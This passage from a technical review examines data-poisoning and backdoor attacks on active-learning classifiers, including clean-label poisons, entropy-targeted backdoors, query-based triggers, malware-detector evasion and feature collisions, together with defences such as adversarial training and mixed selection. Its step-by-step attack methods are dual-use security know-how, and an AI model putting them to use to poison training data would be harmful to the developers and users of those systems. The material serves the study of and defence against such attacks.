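Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. Accuracy on clean test images was between 9% and 61% after standard training, and between 83% and 87% after PGD adversarial training. Three of the attacks show the range:

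| Training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Perturbed towards the correct class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One random pattern added to every image of a class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Generating the random patterns required no model and took about six seconds. They work because the network can identify the class more easily from the pattern than from the picture, so it relies on the pattern and fails when the pattern is missing.

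Adversarial training removes most of the poison's effect, but it lowers accuracy by more than nine percentage points when the data are clean. The theorem also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, though a smaller one can be enough in practice. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that poisons are fragile even when the defender trains with a smaller budget, and finds that they lose their effect gradually as that budget grows.

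Later poisons are harder to remove. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports perturbations that make adversarial training ineffective even when the attacker's model was trained differently from the victim's. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tests perturbations meant to stop others from training on published data. With adversarial training, the model reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with the original data. The comparison appears to be with standard training, so part of the gap is the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

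A poison can also target robustness instead of clean accuracy. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), perturbations towards the correct class make an adversarially trained model more accurate on clean images but less accurate on attacked ones. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy would think the model had improved.

The bound only partly carries over to active learning. It holds for the labelled set in any round if the perturbations stay within budget, but $D$ then consists of the originals of the *selected* inputs. If the attacker has steered selection towards unusual images, a low loss on those originals does not guarantee a low loss on typical test images. Tao and colleagues also leave out learners that treat their data as a sequence, where an attacker could exploit the order of the examples.

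### Adversarial training inside the active learning loop

Guo and colleagues ran the largest test of adversarial training with active learning. The learner selected images from a pool of clean images, received their correct labels and trained on PGD-perturbed versions in place of the originals. The researchers compared 11 acquisition functions, including random choice, on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used six combinations of dataset and network, repeated each experiment three times and trained 15,105 networks in total. On CIFAR-10 the learner started with 1,000 labels and added 500 per round until it had 25,000.

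They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard test that combines several attacks. Without adversarial training, no acquisition function raised robust accuracy above 0.20%, although clean accuracy reached 99.69% on digits. With adversarial training, robust accuracy ranged from 2.35% to 63.85%, depending on the dataset, the acquisition function and the number of labels. Correctly labelled max-loss examples helped these learners when the developer regenerated the examples during training.

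Of the 11 selection methods, random choice, usually the baseline that active learning is supposed to beat, gave the most robust models. Guo and colleagues compared it with each of the other ten on all six combinations under three attacks, and it was significantly better in all 180 statistical tests. Selection by entropy, the score used in Fajri and colleagues' method, was among the worst. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at the end of learning. The last column is a method that Guo and colleagues designed in response.

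| Dataset | Random | Highest entropy | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.30 / 63.85 | 98.47 / 51.88 | 98.59 / 67.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.61 / 31.90 | 64.41 / 18.71 | 73.79 / 33.79 |
| SVHN | 81.28 / 28.17 | 70.98 / 21.57 | 81.41 / 29.81 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18 network) | 75.29 / 37.38 | 71.74 / 32.01 | 74.99 / 38.66 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to biased selection. An entropy-based learner collects inputs that confuse the current model, so its training set differs from the pool. To measure this bias, they compared the distribution of entropy in each selected batch with that in the remaining pool. On SVHN, acquisition functions with more bias produced less robust models in every round, with an average correlation of −0.65. Each correlation rests on only 11 acquisition functions, including random choice, so the evidence suggests that bias is the cause but doesn't prove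 it.

A plausible mechanism is that adversarial training has to make the model classify correctly throughout the ball around each input, and a learner that rarely selects ordinary images trains little on the regions around them. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes work in which models remained vulnerable in sparsely sampled regions even after adversarial training.

The new method, density-based robust sampling with entropy (DRE), makes each batch resemble the pool. The learner calculates the entropy of every unlabelled input and sorts the inputs into 50 intervals. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *DRE*, the journal version of the study, give the number to select from interval $j$ as

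$$n_j = n \cdot \mathrm{PDF}(j),$$

where $n$ is the batch size and $\mathrm{PDF}(j)$ is the share of the pool in that interval. The learner then chooses at random within each interval. If 70% of the pool falls into one low-entropy interval, a batch of 500 takes 350 images from it.

By the end of learning, DRE was 1.1 to 3.8 percentage points more robust than random choice in five of the six combinations and 0.4 points less robust in the other. The advantage was smaller and less consistent early on. A third of the way through, random choice was still slightly more robust on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

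DRE could also make it harder for an attacker to get altered inputs selected. In the earlier example, 100 images in a pool of 10,000 are altered, and the learner can have 1,000 images labelled. If the attacker pushes all 100 into an otherwise empty top entropy interval, a learner that ranks by entropy selects all of them, while DRE selects 10, the same as random choice. Guo and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who can alter the whole pool can also change the distribution that DRE copies.

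Fajri and colleagues report the opposite ranking. Among the five acquisition functions they compared, entropy gave the highest final robust accuracy, 0.56, followed by margin at 0.48. Two methods that favour typical or varied inputs reached 0.33 and 0.35. They did not test random selection, and their learner had only 2,400 labels and trained on clean and perturbed copies together. These differences make it hard to say which result would hold for a learner whose pool is under attack.

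Evidence from a related setting supports Guo and colleagues' broader point that the choice of data matters for robust training. *Improving the Efficiency of Self-Supervised Adversarial Training through Latent Clustering-Based Selection* (2025) used clustering to choose extra unlabelled images and reached nearly the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times fewer of them.

### Harm that remains when the labels are right, and when they are not

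Even a weak poison can hurt an active learner by using up its scarce labels. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images reached 82.30% accuracy. Adding 45,000 correctly labelled poisoned images raised this to 85.34%, while adding 5,000 clean images instead raised it to 87.90%. An active learner that chose the poisoned images would have used 45,000 labels and gained less than it could have from 5,000 clean images.

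An attack that only changes the ranking can waste labels in a similar way, and adversarial training would not recover them.

Defending against the attack with adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the clean accuracy of Guo and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 92.23% to 75.29% with random selection, and from 94.53% to 71.74% with entropy-based selection. A developer who switched to adversarial training because of a suspected attack could therefore reduce accuracy more than a weak attack would have.

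The annotator may also get the label wrong. This is unlikely for a clear photograph, because the perturbation budget keeps the change too small for the annotator to notice. An uncertainty attack moves an image towards the model's decision boundary, but a person may still find the image easy to label. Mistakes are more likely with a larger budget, or with images that people already find difficult, such as blurred scans. Fowl, Tao and Guo and their colleagues all took the correct labels from the datasets, so their results don't show how often annotators would make these mistakes.

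If the oracle is itself a network, the perturbation might fool it too, which could help the learner. In Fowl and colleagues' relabelling test, the wrong labels matched the features in the altered images and made the images far more useful for training than the correct labels did. That result applies when every training image is altered and the labelling network is the one the attacker used.

### The claim that an adaptive attack degrades the learner

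Fajri and colleagues write that perturbing the pool leads to "degraded model performance". This doesn't follow from the max-loss formula alone, because adversarial training uses the same formula to generate its examples. The effect depends on how long each perturbation stays in use and what else is in the training set.

An adaptive attack on the pool falls between the two cases. The attacker can recompute perturbations only for examples still in the pool, so each labelled batch keeps perturbations computed against a different model. If the model changes little between rounds, these perturbations may resemble one another and act like a single frozen poison. If it changes a lot, they may partly cancel, as in the toy problem, and push the learner towards features that survive many perturbations. The initial clean labels weaken the poison in either case. Neither Fowl and colleagues nor Tao and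 colleagues tested a training set built up this way, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

The experiment in Fajri and colleagues' paper doesn't settle the matter either. The learner trains on labelled examples together with perturbed copies of them, which is close to ordinary adversarial training. The clean originals stay in the training set, and when half of Fowl and colleagues' training data was clean, even a strong frozen poison lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points compared with leaving the poisoned images out.

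## Attackers that recompute after every round, and the access they need

Researchers have attacked active learners since at least 2012. Their attackers usually try to control which inputs the learner selects for labeling, rather than raise the current model's loss as in the max-loss formula. To do this, they have to keep up with a ranking of inputs that changes at every retraining.

### The first attacks on selection

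In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) considered systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, and described the contest between attacker and learner as a game. They proposed two attacks, one that adds examples and one that deletes them. Both made a naive-Bayes learner (a simple probabilistic classifier) choose its examples less efficiently. Deletion leaves no altered example for an annotator to notice, but the later attackers described below all add or alter examples.

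In a 2014 paper, Brad Miller and colleagues argued that security systems need active learning more than most, because attackers keep trying to evade classifiers, which creates a constant need for new labels. A separate group, David Miller and colleagues, described and criticised that paper's example attack in a 2017 review. In each round, the attacker adds one point near the current decision boundary, where the learner will look for its next query. The attacker picks the point that would reduce accuracy the most once labelled.

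David Miller and colleagues object that this attacker knows too much. The attacker knows the exact classifier after every round and also the true joint distribution of inputs and classes. Even an insider would not have that distribution, and anyone who did could use it to build the best possible classifier.

They also think the attack depends on wrong labels. Suppose the true boundary between minus and plus is at 0, but the learner has put it at 0.5. A point at 0.4 is a plus, but the learner predicts minus. If the oracle answers "plus", the learner moves its boundary towards the true one. If the oracle answers "minus", the label supports the learner's mistake. The 2014 paper is not explicit on this point, but *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* also describes the attack as working if the oracle's labels are somewhat noisy.

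### Adding the least useful point

David Miller and colleagues asked whether an attacker could still do harm when the oracle labels every point consistently with the best boundary. Their learner is a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary chosen to lie far from the nearest examples on either side. The learner requests one label at a time, normally for the point closest to the boundary, and retrains after each answer. The attacker has access to all the information the learner has and adds one new point to the pool before each selection.

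To make candidates, the attacker projects every labelled and unlabelled point onto the current boundary. If the boundary consists of the points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, the projection of $x$ is

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If a slightly tilted boundary has $w = (1, 0.2)$ and $b = 0$, projecting the point $(2, 1)$ onto it moves the point about 2.16, to about $(-0.12, 0.58)$. If the true boundary is the vertical axis, the original point is on the right of it and the projection is on the left, so the oracle correctly gives the new point the opposite label.

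This attack has no perturbation budget, because the attacker moves each point as far as the boundary requires. That makes it more powerful than a max-loss perturbation in one respect, but also easier for a person to notice.

All the candidates lie exactly on the boundary, so the learner would select any of them. The attacker chooses the one with the lowest expected utility, which measures how good the model would be after learning that point's label. In condensed form,

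$$\tilde U(x) = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c\,|\,x)\; A\big(\theta_{+(x,c)}\big).$$

Here $\theta_{+(x,c)}$ stands for the parameters after retraining with $x$ labelled as class $c$, and $A$ is the average probability, over all points, that the retrained model gives to the correct label. The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of unlabelled points, so it uses the current model's probabilities instead. A learner could also rank the pool by this score and select the point with the highest value, which would be close to the opposite of the attacker's choice.

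Unlike the max-loss formula, expected utility accounts for how the next retraining will change the model, which takes a lot of computation. With 200 candidates and two possible labels for each, the attacker has to train about 400 models before the first query alone. That is easy for a linear classifier with a handful of labelled examples, but impractical for a large neural network. The score also depends on the current model's predictions, which are least reliable at the start of learning, when the attacker has the most to gain.

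### Delay with correct labels

The first test used two overlapping clouds of points, drawn from normal distributions centred at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which classifies 97.7% of points correctly. The learner started with five labelled points per class and a pool of 190, and the oracle labelled every point by which side of that axis it was on.

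In one trial, the learner chose the attacker's point every time, and after nine queries its boundary had visibly tilted away from the vertical. Over ten trials, the attack raised the average test error for about the first 15 queries. After that, the learner recovered and found a good boundary.

In this simple problem, the attack can end up helping the learner, because once the learner's boundary is nearly right, a correctly labelled point on it can help refine it. David Miller and colleagues expect that the damage would last if the labels were wrong.

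In the second, harder test, the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes in MNIST, using 784 pixel values instead of two coordinates. It again started with five labels per class, and the researchers tested it on 918 other images. The attack delayed learning for much longer than in two dimensions, probably because a boundary in 784 dimensions can be wrong in many more directions, so each badly placed label leaves more of the error uncorrected.

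Some of the injected images looked like a five and a six superimposed. Such an image has no correct label, so the researchers used a classifier trained on the whole dataset as the oracle, and it always chose a digit. A human annotator might refuse to label the image, a possibility David Miller and colleagues themselves raise when they criticise earlier attacks. A refusal would keep the image out of the training set, but the learner would still have wasted a query, so the delay might shrink but not disappear.

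### Mixed selection and its cost

If the learner always queries the most uncertain point, an attacker with access to the current model can get its own points chosen for every query. David Miller and colleagues propose that the learner instead select the point with the highest expected utility with probability $p$, and the most uncertain point otherwise. At $p = 0.75$, one query in four goes to the most uncertain point on average. The attacker chooses its points to have low utility, so the other three queries will usually avoid them. The attacker's share of the labels should fall from 100% to around 25%.

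In both tests, the learner did better under attack as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75. On the digits, a learner with $p = 0.75$ reduced its error quickly and steadily despite the attack.

The researchers report no significant loss in accuracy or speed of learning without an attack, but the defence is not free:

- On the digits, pure uncertainty sampling was the best strategy when nobody attacked.
- The learner has to retrain for every point in the pool and each possible label to calculate expected utility, which would be impractical with a large network.
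- Expected utility can't replace uncertainty sampling altogether. Used alone, it gave the fastest start, but it selected too many points from one class and ended with a worse boundary.
- Uncertainty sampling is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet. A security system that uses it less may take longer to find a new kind of attack.

The learner can instead mix in random selection, which requires no retraining. Random selection alone resisted the attack in both tests, but it was less accurate than the mixed strategies on the two clouds and performed poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

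The attacker in these tests responded to the model but not to the defence. An attacker who knew that the learner used both rules could add some points with high apparent utility, or add more than one point per round. The results therefore show that mixing the rules weakens this attack, but not how well mixing would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

### Poisoned images with high entropy

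ALA, an attack by Zhi and colleagues, has the more specific goal of planting a backdoor. The trained model then assigns any input containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, to a target class chosen by the attacker, and classifies other inputs normally. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so the oracle labels them correctly and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class.

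The setting is a deployed model that has to adapt to new data. The researchers created the new data by blurring or otherwise corrupting test images until the model misclassified them. Before the images enter the pool, the attacker can read the current model and modify a small share of them, either 0.5% or 1.0%. The attack has four steps:

1. Rank the incoming images by their predictive entropy under the current model.
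2. Go down the ranking, identify the images by hand and keep those that belong to the target class, until there are enough.
3. For each of these, make many slightly different versions, add the trigger to each, and keep the version with the highest entropy. Repeat the step from that version, up to 15 times.
4. Put the final versions in the pool.

The second step requires the attacker to label many images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten classes, so a 0.5% attack needs 50 images of the target class. If a tenth of the top-ranked images belong to that class, the attacker has to label about 500 to find them, which is half the learner's labelling budget of 1,000.

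Zhi and colleagues report success rates of up to 94%, reached on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers. Success means that the model assigns a test image with the trigger to the target class. The table gives results for their stronger trigger, a faint wave pattern, with 1.0% of the pool poisoned and the third step repeated 15 times. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images that the learner had selected by the end, followed by the success rate.

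| How the learner selects | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.4% / 19.9% | 10.1% / 21.6% | 11.0% / 84.4% |
| Entropy | 73.6% / 48.1% | 79.7% / 34.2% | 86.2% / 94.0% |
| Margin | 27.0% / 38.1% | 11.5% / 27.0% | 23.6% / 90.6% |
| Least confidence | 82.0% / 52.2% | 76.0% / 34.8% | 88.6% / 94.1% |

On SVHN, the backdoor works almost as well when the learner selects images at random. Entropy-based selection selects about eight times as many poisoned images but raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. CIFAR-10 better illustrates the danger of active learning, because the success rate there more than doubles, from 19.9% to 48.1%.

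Margin-based learners select far fewer of the poisoned images. The attacker optimises for entropy, and an image can have fairly high entropy while one class still has a clear lead over the second. The attack evidently does not often make all classes equally likely, which would maximise every uncertainty score.

The attack can fail even when the learner selects most of the poisoned images. With the other trigger, which relies on PGD perturbations of up to 32 brightness levels, an entropy-based learner on SVHN selected 67.3% of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate stayed at 10.1%, about the level of random guessing. It remained there even when the researchers forced the learner to take every poisoned image in the first round.

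The attack did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer would not detect it by monitoring accuracy, but counting the labels in each batch might reveal it. On CIFAR-10, with 1.0% of the pool poisoned, an entropy-based learner selected 73.4% of the poisoned images in the first round. The learner labels 1% of the pool per round, so nearly three-quarters of its first batch was poisoned images, all from the same class. Zhi and colleagues suggest checking selected inputs for anomalies, and a batch dominated by one class would be an obvious anomaly.

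### One optimisation or many

ALA's design allows the attacker to use the latest model in every round, but the reported results seem to come from images optimised once, against the starting model. Zhi and colleagues attribute the low selection rates in later rounds to a shift in the decision boundary after the first round, which made images "optimized based on the previous model" less uncertain. They conclude that an attacker who can only alter images before they enter the pool should get as many as possible selected immediately.

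The CIFAR-10 example supports this. After the first round, 26.6% of the poisoned images remained. Over the next nine rounds, the learner selected less than 1% of these, although random selection would have picked about 9%. Part of the reason may be that the remaining images were the ones the model was least uncertain about. The model may also have learned the trigger from the first batch and become confident about any other image that contained it.

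An attacker who could recompute the images would try to make the model uncertain about the leftover ones again. They would probably keep the backdoor trigger the same and change only the rest of each image, because the model has to see one pattern repeatedly to learn it.

### What the attacker has to know

All three attacks since 2014 assume that the attacker knows the current model. Zhi and colleagues tested substitutes by optimising poisoned images on a network with a different architecture, or with the same architecture but different random starting values. In both cases, the selection rate and the success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Standard techniques for making attacks work across models did not help. Networks with similar accuracy can be uncertain about very different images, so an attacker needs the learner's own scores.

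ALA's optimisation uses only the model's predicted probabilities, so an attacker could in principle get these scores by querying the deployed model, without reading its parameters. The researchers generated 100 versions of each image in each of up to 15 repetitions, for a maximum of 1,500 versions per image. Poisoning 100 images would therefore take up to 150,000 queries, and the attacker would have to repeat them after every retraining to keep up with the learner.

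*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) shows that query access can be enough. The attacker can send inputs to the deployed model and submit unlabelled images for possible training, but can't see the model's architecture or parameters. In the easier, grey-box version, the attacker sees the model's probabilities and knows the acquisition function. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted class and doesn't know the acquisition function.

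The attacker trains a separate network to generate a trigger that people can't easily see and that makes the victim model uncertain. If the attacker can see the model's class probabilities, it can aim directly for a small margin between the top two classes. Otherwise, it looks for triggers that make the model misclassify an image, assuming that wrong predictions often have low confidence. The experiments used up to about 520,000 queries. Fewer were sometimes enough, but the trigger was then usually easier to see.

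On ImageNet, the retrained model assigned the attacker's chosen class to more than 90% of images with the trigger, with less than 0.1% of the training data poisoned. The black-box attack was less reliable on smaller images, with average success rates of 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN. The attacker used a stronger trigger at test time than in the training images, which makes success easier but the pattern more visible.

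Adversarial training reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from over 60% to between 15.5% and 23.2%, depending on the trigger's strength.

David Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that a service could easily detect someone trying to copy its model with random queries, because the inputs would look nothing like normal data. That defence would be less effective here, since the queries are real photographs with a faint pattern. The service might still detect the attacker from the number of queries. An attacker who wanted a new trigger after each retraining would have to send hundreds of thousands more queries before the next selection.

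### Human annotators and repeated retraining

Most studies of clean-label poisoning assume that annotators will label the altered images correctly. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this assumption on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform that sends images to paid workers for labelling. They attacked their own model with triggered images from their earlier experiments. By default, the platform requests a human label when the margin is below 0.5, and every triggered image fell below that threshold.

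The researchers then mixed 210 triggered images with 790 clean ones and collected three workers' labels for each. The workers gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker intended, compared with 99.1% correct labels for clean images. The other four triggered images were labeled "unsure". The intended label was the true class of each photograph, so the workers identified the contents correctly but didn't treat the pattern as a reason to reject the image.

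Having workers label the images gives stronger evidence than assigning labels from a dataset, though the task was easy. Workers chose from five clearly different classes, such as a motor home and a dog breed, and nobody had warned them about tampering. The researchers inferred that the attack would succeed because the same images had worked in their simulated learner, but they did not retrain the model on the workers' labels.

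Repeated retraining strengthened the attack. For one ImageNet class, adding 256 triggered images in each of two rounds gave a higher success rate than adding 512 in a single round. Weaker triggers, which are harder to notice, also reached high success rates when the attacker continued for more rounds. A defender who checks each batch separately could miss an attack that builds up over several rounds.

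The attacker used the same trigger throughout, so these gains came from repetition, not from adapting to the updated model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also used a learner that examines inputs as they arrive and discards those with too large a margin, so the poisoned images only had to stay below a margin threshold. In a pool, they would have to outrank other images for a limited number of labels.

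An attacker who can change images after the learner has selected them avoids this competition. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez (2025) found that poisoning after selection consistently gave higher success rates than poisoning before it, even when the attacker altered few images.

Such an attacker responds to the learner's choices without needing to predict them. Mendez notes that attackers rarely have this access in practice. With this approach, a clean-label attacker is also limited to images that the learner has already chosen, and has little to poison if few of them belong to the target class.

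### Malware detection

Malware developers often submit early versions of their code to public scanning services, read the results and change the code until no detector recognises it, according to research cited in *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Detectors lose accuracy as malware changes, a problem known as concept drift. According to the paper, the main remedy is active learning, in which experts label some of the new samples at regular intervals and the detector retrains on them.

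These developers don't need a copy of the model, because a detector's verdict shows them whether a change worked. Most presumably want to avoid detection and have no interest in the detector's training. But if experts later label the revised samples, those samples become training data, and the developers influence the learner without trying to.

*Trident* compares a new detector with a conventional one that retrains every month on a random 1% of the previous month's samples. It does not test an attack. Monthly retraining raised the conventional detector's recall, the share of malware it caught, from 93.6% to 95.8%. Saul and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random choice worked about as well as more complex selection methods on the same dataset. Where this is true, a defender could choose samples at random with little loss of accuracy, and attackers would have no ranking to exploit.

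In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) retrained a malware detector in each of five months and attacked each version separately. PGD got every tested malware sample past the undefended detector in all five months. However, it changed the numerical representation of each file, and a working program with that representation may not exist. A second attack, which used only the detector's score, modified the programs themselves without changing what they do and succeeded 13% of the time.

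This attacker recomputes after every update, but only to evade the finished detector. The attacker did not add modified files to the next month's training data, and the researchers chose the 500 samples for each update at random. The study therefore measures how vulnerable each version is, not whether an attacker could influence sample selection or make the next version worse.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on sample selection by a drift detector, which picks the most unusual new samples for human analysts, much as an acquisition function would. The attacker wants malware both to pass as harmless software and to stay out of the 500 samples that the analysts will examine. In ALA, by contrast, the attacker wants the poisoned inputs to be labelled.

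The attacker knows only 10% of the original training data and uses it to build substitute models, then computes a single change to apply to every malware file. On one dataset, a moderately large change got 97.6% of malware past the classifier alone. Larger changes could reduce success against the complete system. With CADE, one of the two drift detectors, larger changes made the files so unlike the training data that the detector sent them to the analysts.

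Substitute models were useful here, although they failed for ALA. The attackers' different goals may explain why. To hide a file, an attacker can push it deep into the region that most models would classify as harmless. But an attacker who wants to attract a label has to find inputs on which one particular model has low confidence, and another model may have low confidence on different inputs.

Yang and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack that used correctly labelled harmless files containing a trigger. The detector and classifier retrained once, and the attacker did not recompute the trigger for the new models. The researchers ranked the poisoned files only against one another before adding them to the training data, so the results don't show how many would have been selected from a normal stream of files. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful, because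 the retrained drift detector placed files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless software.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) combines monthly active learning with continuing attacks. In one setting, attackers try to evade each month's detector, but their samples never enter training. In another, the attacker modifies every malware sample from January 2022 onwards, and the modified versions replace the originals in active learning. Comparing the two settings can separate the weakness of each detector from the effect of training on attacked data. Control over every malware sample is a generous assumption, since real malware comes from many developers who don't coordinate their changes.

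*NetGuise* (2026) lets both sides adapt over several rounds in a related field, internet traffic classification. A censor retrains on disguised traffic from the previous round, and the evader then trains a new system to disguise its traffic. The censor gained less from each round because the evader moved to rarer patterns that the classifier had not yet learned. The evader did this without querying the deployed classifier, using a substitute model and representative outputs from the previous round. The censor received examples of the disguised traffic without having to choose which to label, so the experiment does not test an attack on an acquisition function.

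## Attacks fixed in advance, and what adapting adds

An attacker who fixes the perturbations in advance can't respond when the learner retrains, so whether the altered data still work ten rounds later depends on how much the model has changed.

### A fixed attack that retraining doesn't weaken

Müller and Böttinger attacked learners made of two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The extractor is a large network, already trained on other data, that turns each image or sound into a list of numbers called features. The head is a small network that turns the features into class probabilities. Only the head trains during active learning, because a few hundred labels are not enough to train an extractor with 25 million weights. The attacker can download the same frozen extractor.

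For each input $x_i$, the attacker looks for the change

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_\delta \; \|f(x_i+\delta)-\mu\|_2 + \beta\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $f$ is the extractor. The first term pulls the features towards a point $\mu$, which is the same for every input. The second keeps the change small, with the weight $\beta$ taking the place of a strict budget. An altered dog still looks like a dog and an altered ship like a ship, so the annotator labels both correctly. The head, however, receives almost the same features for both. Researchers call this a feature collision.

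The attackers set $\mu$ to a vector of zeros, which clean inputs rarely come close to. In a one-layer head, zero features multiply every weight by zero and leave only the bias terms, so the classes tie whenever these terms are equal.

The attackers spread their poisoned items evenly over ten classes, so when the items are labelled correctly, the head is trained on the same features with ten different labels. The best it can do is give each class a probability of 10%, which is maximum entropy. A learner normally becomes more certain about a kind of image after labelling a few examples, but here each new label is further evidence that the features don't determine the class, so retraining helps the attack.

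In the experiments, the learner started with 20 clean labels and requested 500 more, ranking the pool by entropy. The attackers had added 500 poisoned items.

| Data | Layers in head | Poisoned items chosen | Expected with random choice | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (photographs) | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
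| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

In the first row, the learner used all 500 labels on images that its head could barely tell apart. In the second, it chose 430 poisoned images and 70 clean ones, which may be why its accuracy fell much less. Müller and Böttinger don't report the accuracy after the first 20 labels, which would show how much of the damage came from wasting labels and how much from training on misleading examples.

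Each poisoned photograph took about two minutes to compute on an ordinary processor, or roughly 16 hours for all 500.

### When the extractor changes

The researchers report that the attack stopped working completely when they trained the extractor along with the head, but they give no figures. Their explanation is that the extractor learns from the annotator's labels to tell the colliding inputs apart, much as it would in adversarial training. Training the extractor is hard to use as a defence because the learner has too few labels to do it in the early rounds, when the poisoned items are already entering the training set.

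Studies outside active learning report success rates. The attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) uses feature collisions to make a model misclassify one chosen image. It succeeded every time against a frozen feature extractor, but at most 60% of the time when the victim retrained all layers, even with 50 poisoned images. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the victim's training on the poisoned images, which changes the extractor.

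The same pattern appears when the attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), one poisoning method reduced accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% when the victim trained only a linear head. When the victim trained the whole network from the same starting point, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 68.79%.

A fixed attack can still work after the extractor changes if the attacker plans for those changes. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes poisoned images that cause the extractor, as it trains, to move the target image towards the wrong class. These images worked on a victim that fine-tuned its network, but the *Poison Frogs* method failed in that setting unless the attacker also blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image.

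Freezing the extractor can also protect the learner. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on 100 successive sets of data, ten of which were poisoned. Accuracy was steadier for a model with a frozen, pretrained extractor than for a small network trained from scratch. The comparison is loose because the two models learned from different datasets, but freezing plausibly helped because poisoned data can't damage features that never change. In Müller and Böttinger's setting, freezing is dangerous because the attacker knows exactly what those features are.

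### Staleness in numbers

A fixed perturbation can point in the wrong direction after the model changes. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where $p(+\,|\,x)=\sigma(x)$, the model predicts plus at 0.2, so the pseudo-label attacker with a budget of 1 moves that input left to −0.8. If retraining then shifts the boundary from 0 to 0.5 without changing the slope, giving $p(+\,|\,x)=\sigma(x-0.5)$, the model predicts minus for the original input, and an attacker who recomputes moves it right to 1.2 instead.

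| Version of the input | Position | Distance from new boundary | Loss on new pseudo-label (minus) | Loss if the true class is plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Old perturbation | −0.8 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.54 |
| Recomputed perturbation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

The old perturbation gives a lower loss on the new pseudo-label than the clean input does, so by this measure it is worse for the attacker than leaving the input alone. A recomputed perturbation gives twice the clean input's loss.

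The change is sudden. With the boundary at 0.19, the model still predicts plus for the clean input, and the old perturbation gives a loss of 1.31, the highest any attack within the budget could achieve. At 0.21, the pseudo-label flips and the loss drops to 0.31. The perturbation of an input at 2.0 would keep pointing the right way until the boundary passed 2.0. Perturbations of inputs near the boundary therefore become outdated first, and an uncertainty-based learner prioritizes those inputs.

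The last column complicates this result because the learner trains on the oracle's label, and if that label is plus, the stale perturbation is the most harmful of the three versions. If the new model's probabilities are accurate, the input has a 43% chance of being a plus, and the expected loss on the true label is 0.68 for the clean input, 0.79 for the stale perturbation and 0.81 for the recomputed one. Recomputing raises the loss on the guessed label by 0.86 but the expected loss on the true label by only 0.01.

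A stale perturbation matters more to an attacker who wants the input selected. In round 1, an uncertainty attacker moves the input from 0.2 to 0, onto the boundary. After the boundary shifts to 0.5, the perturbed input is 0.5 away from it and the clean input is 0.3 away, so the attack now makes selection *less* likely. Recomputing the perturbation would put the input back on the boundary.

With more than one feature, the boundary can turn as well as shift. Suppose an attacker pushes an input straight towards a linear boundary, with a limit on the push's Euclidean length. If the boundary then turns by an angle $\varphi$, the same push moves the input only $\cos\varphi$ times as far towards the new boundary. The push loses half its effect at 60 degrees and all of it at 90, so the attack goes stale gradually as the boundary turns.

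### What knowing the order is worth

Most measurements of what attackers gain by adapting come from online learning, where examples arrive in a stream and the learner updates its model after each one or each small batch. Unlike active learners, these learners don't choose their data. Some of the studies also measure something other than the attacker's reaction to the model.

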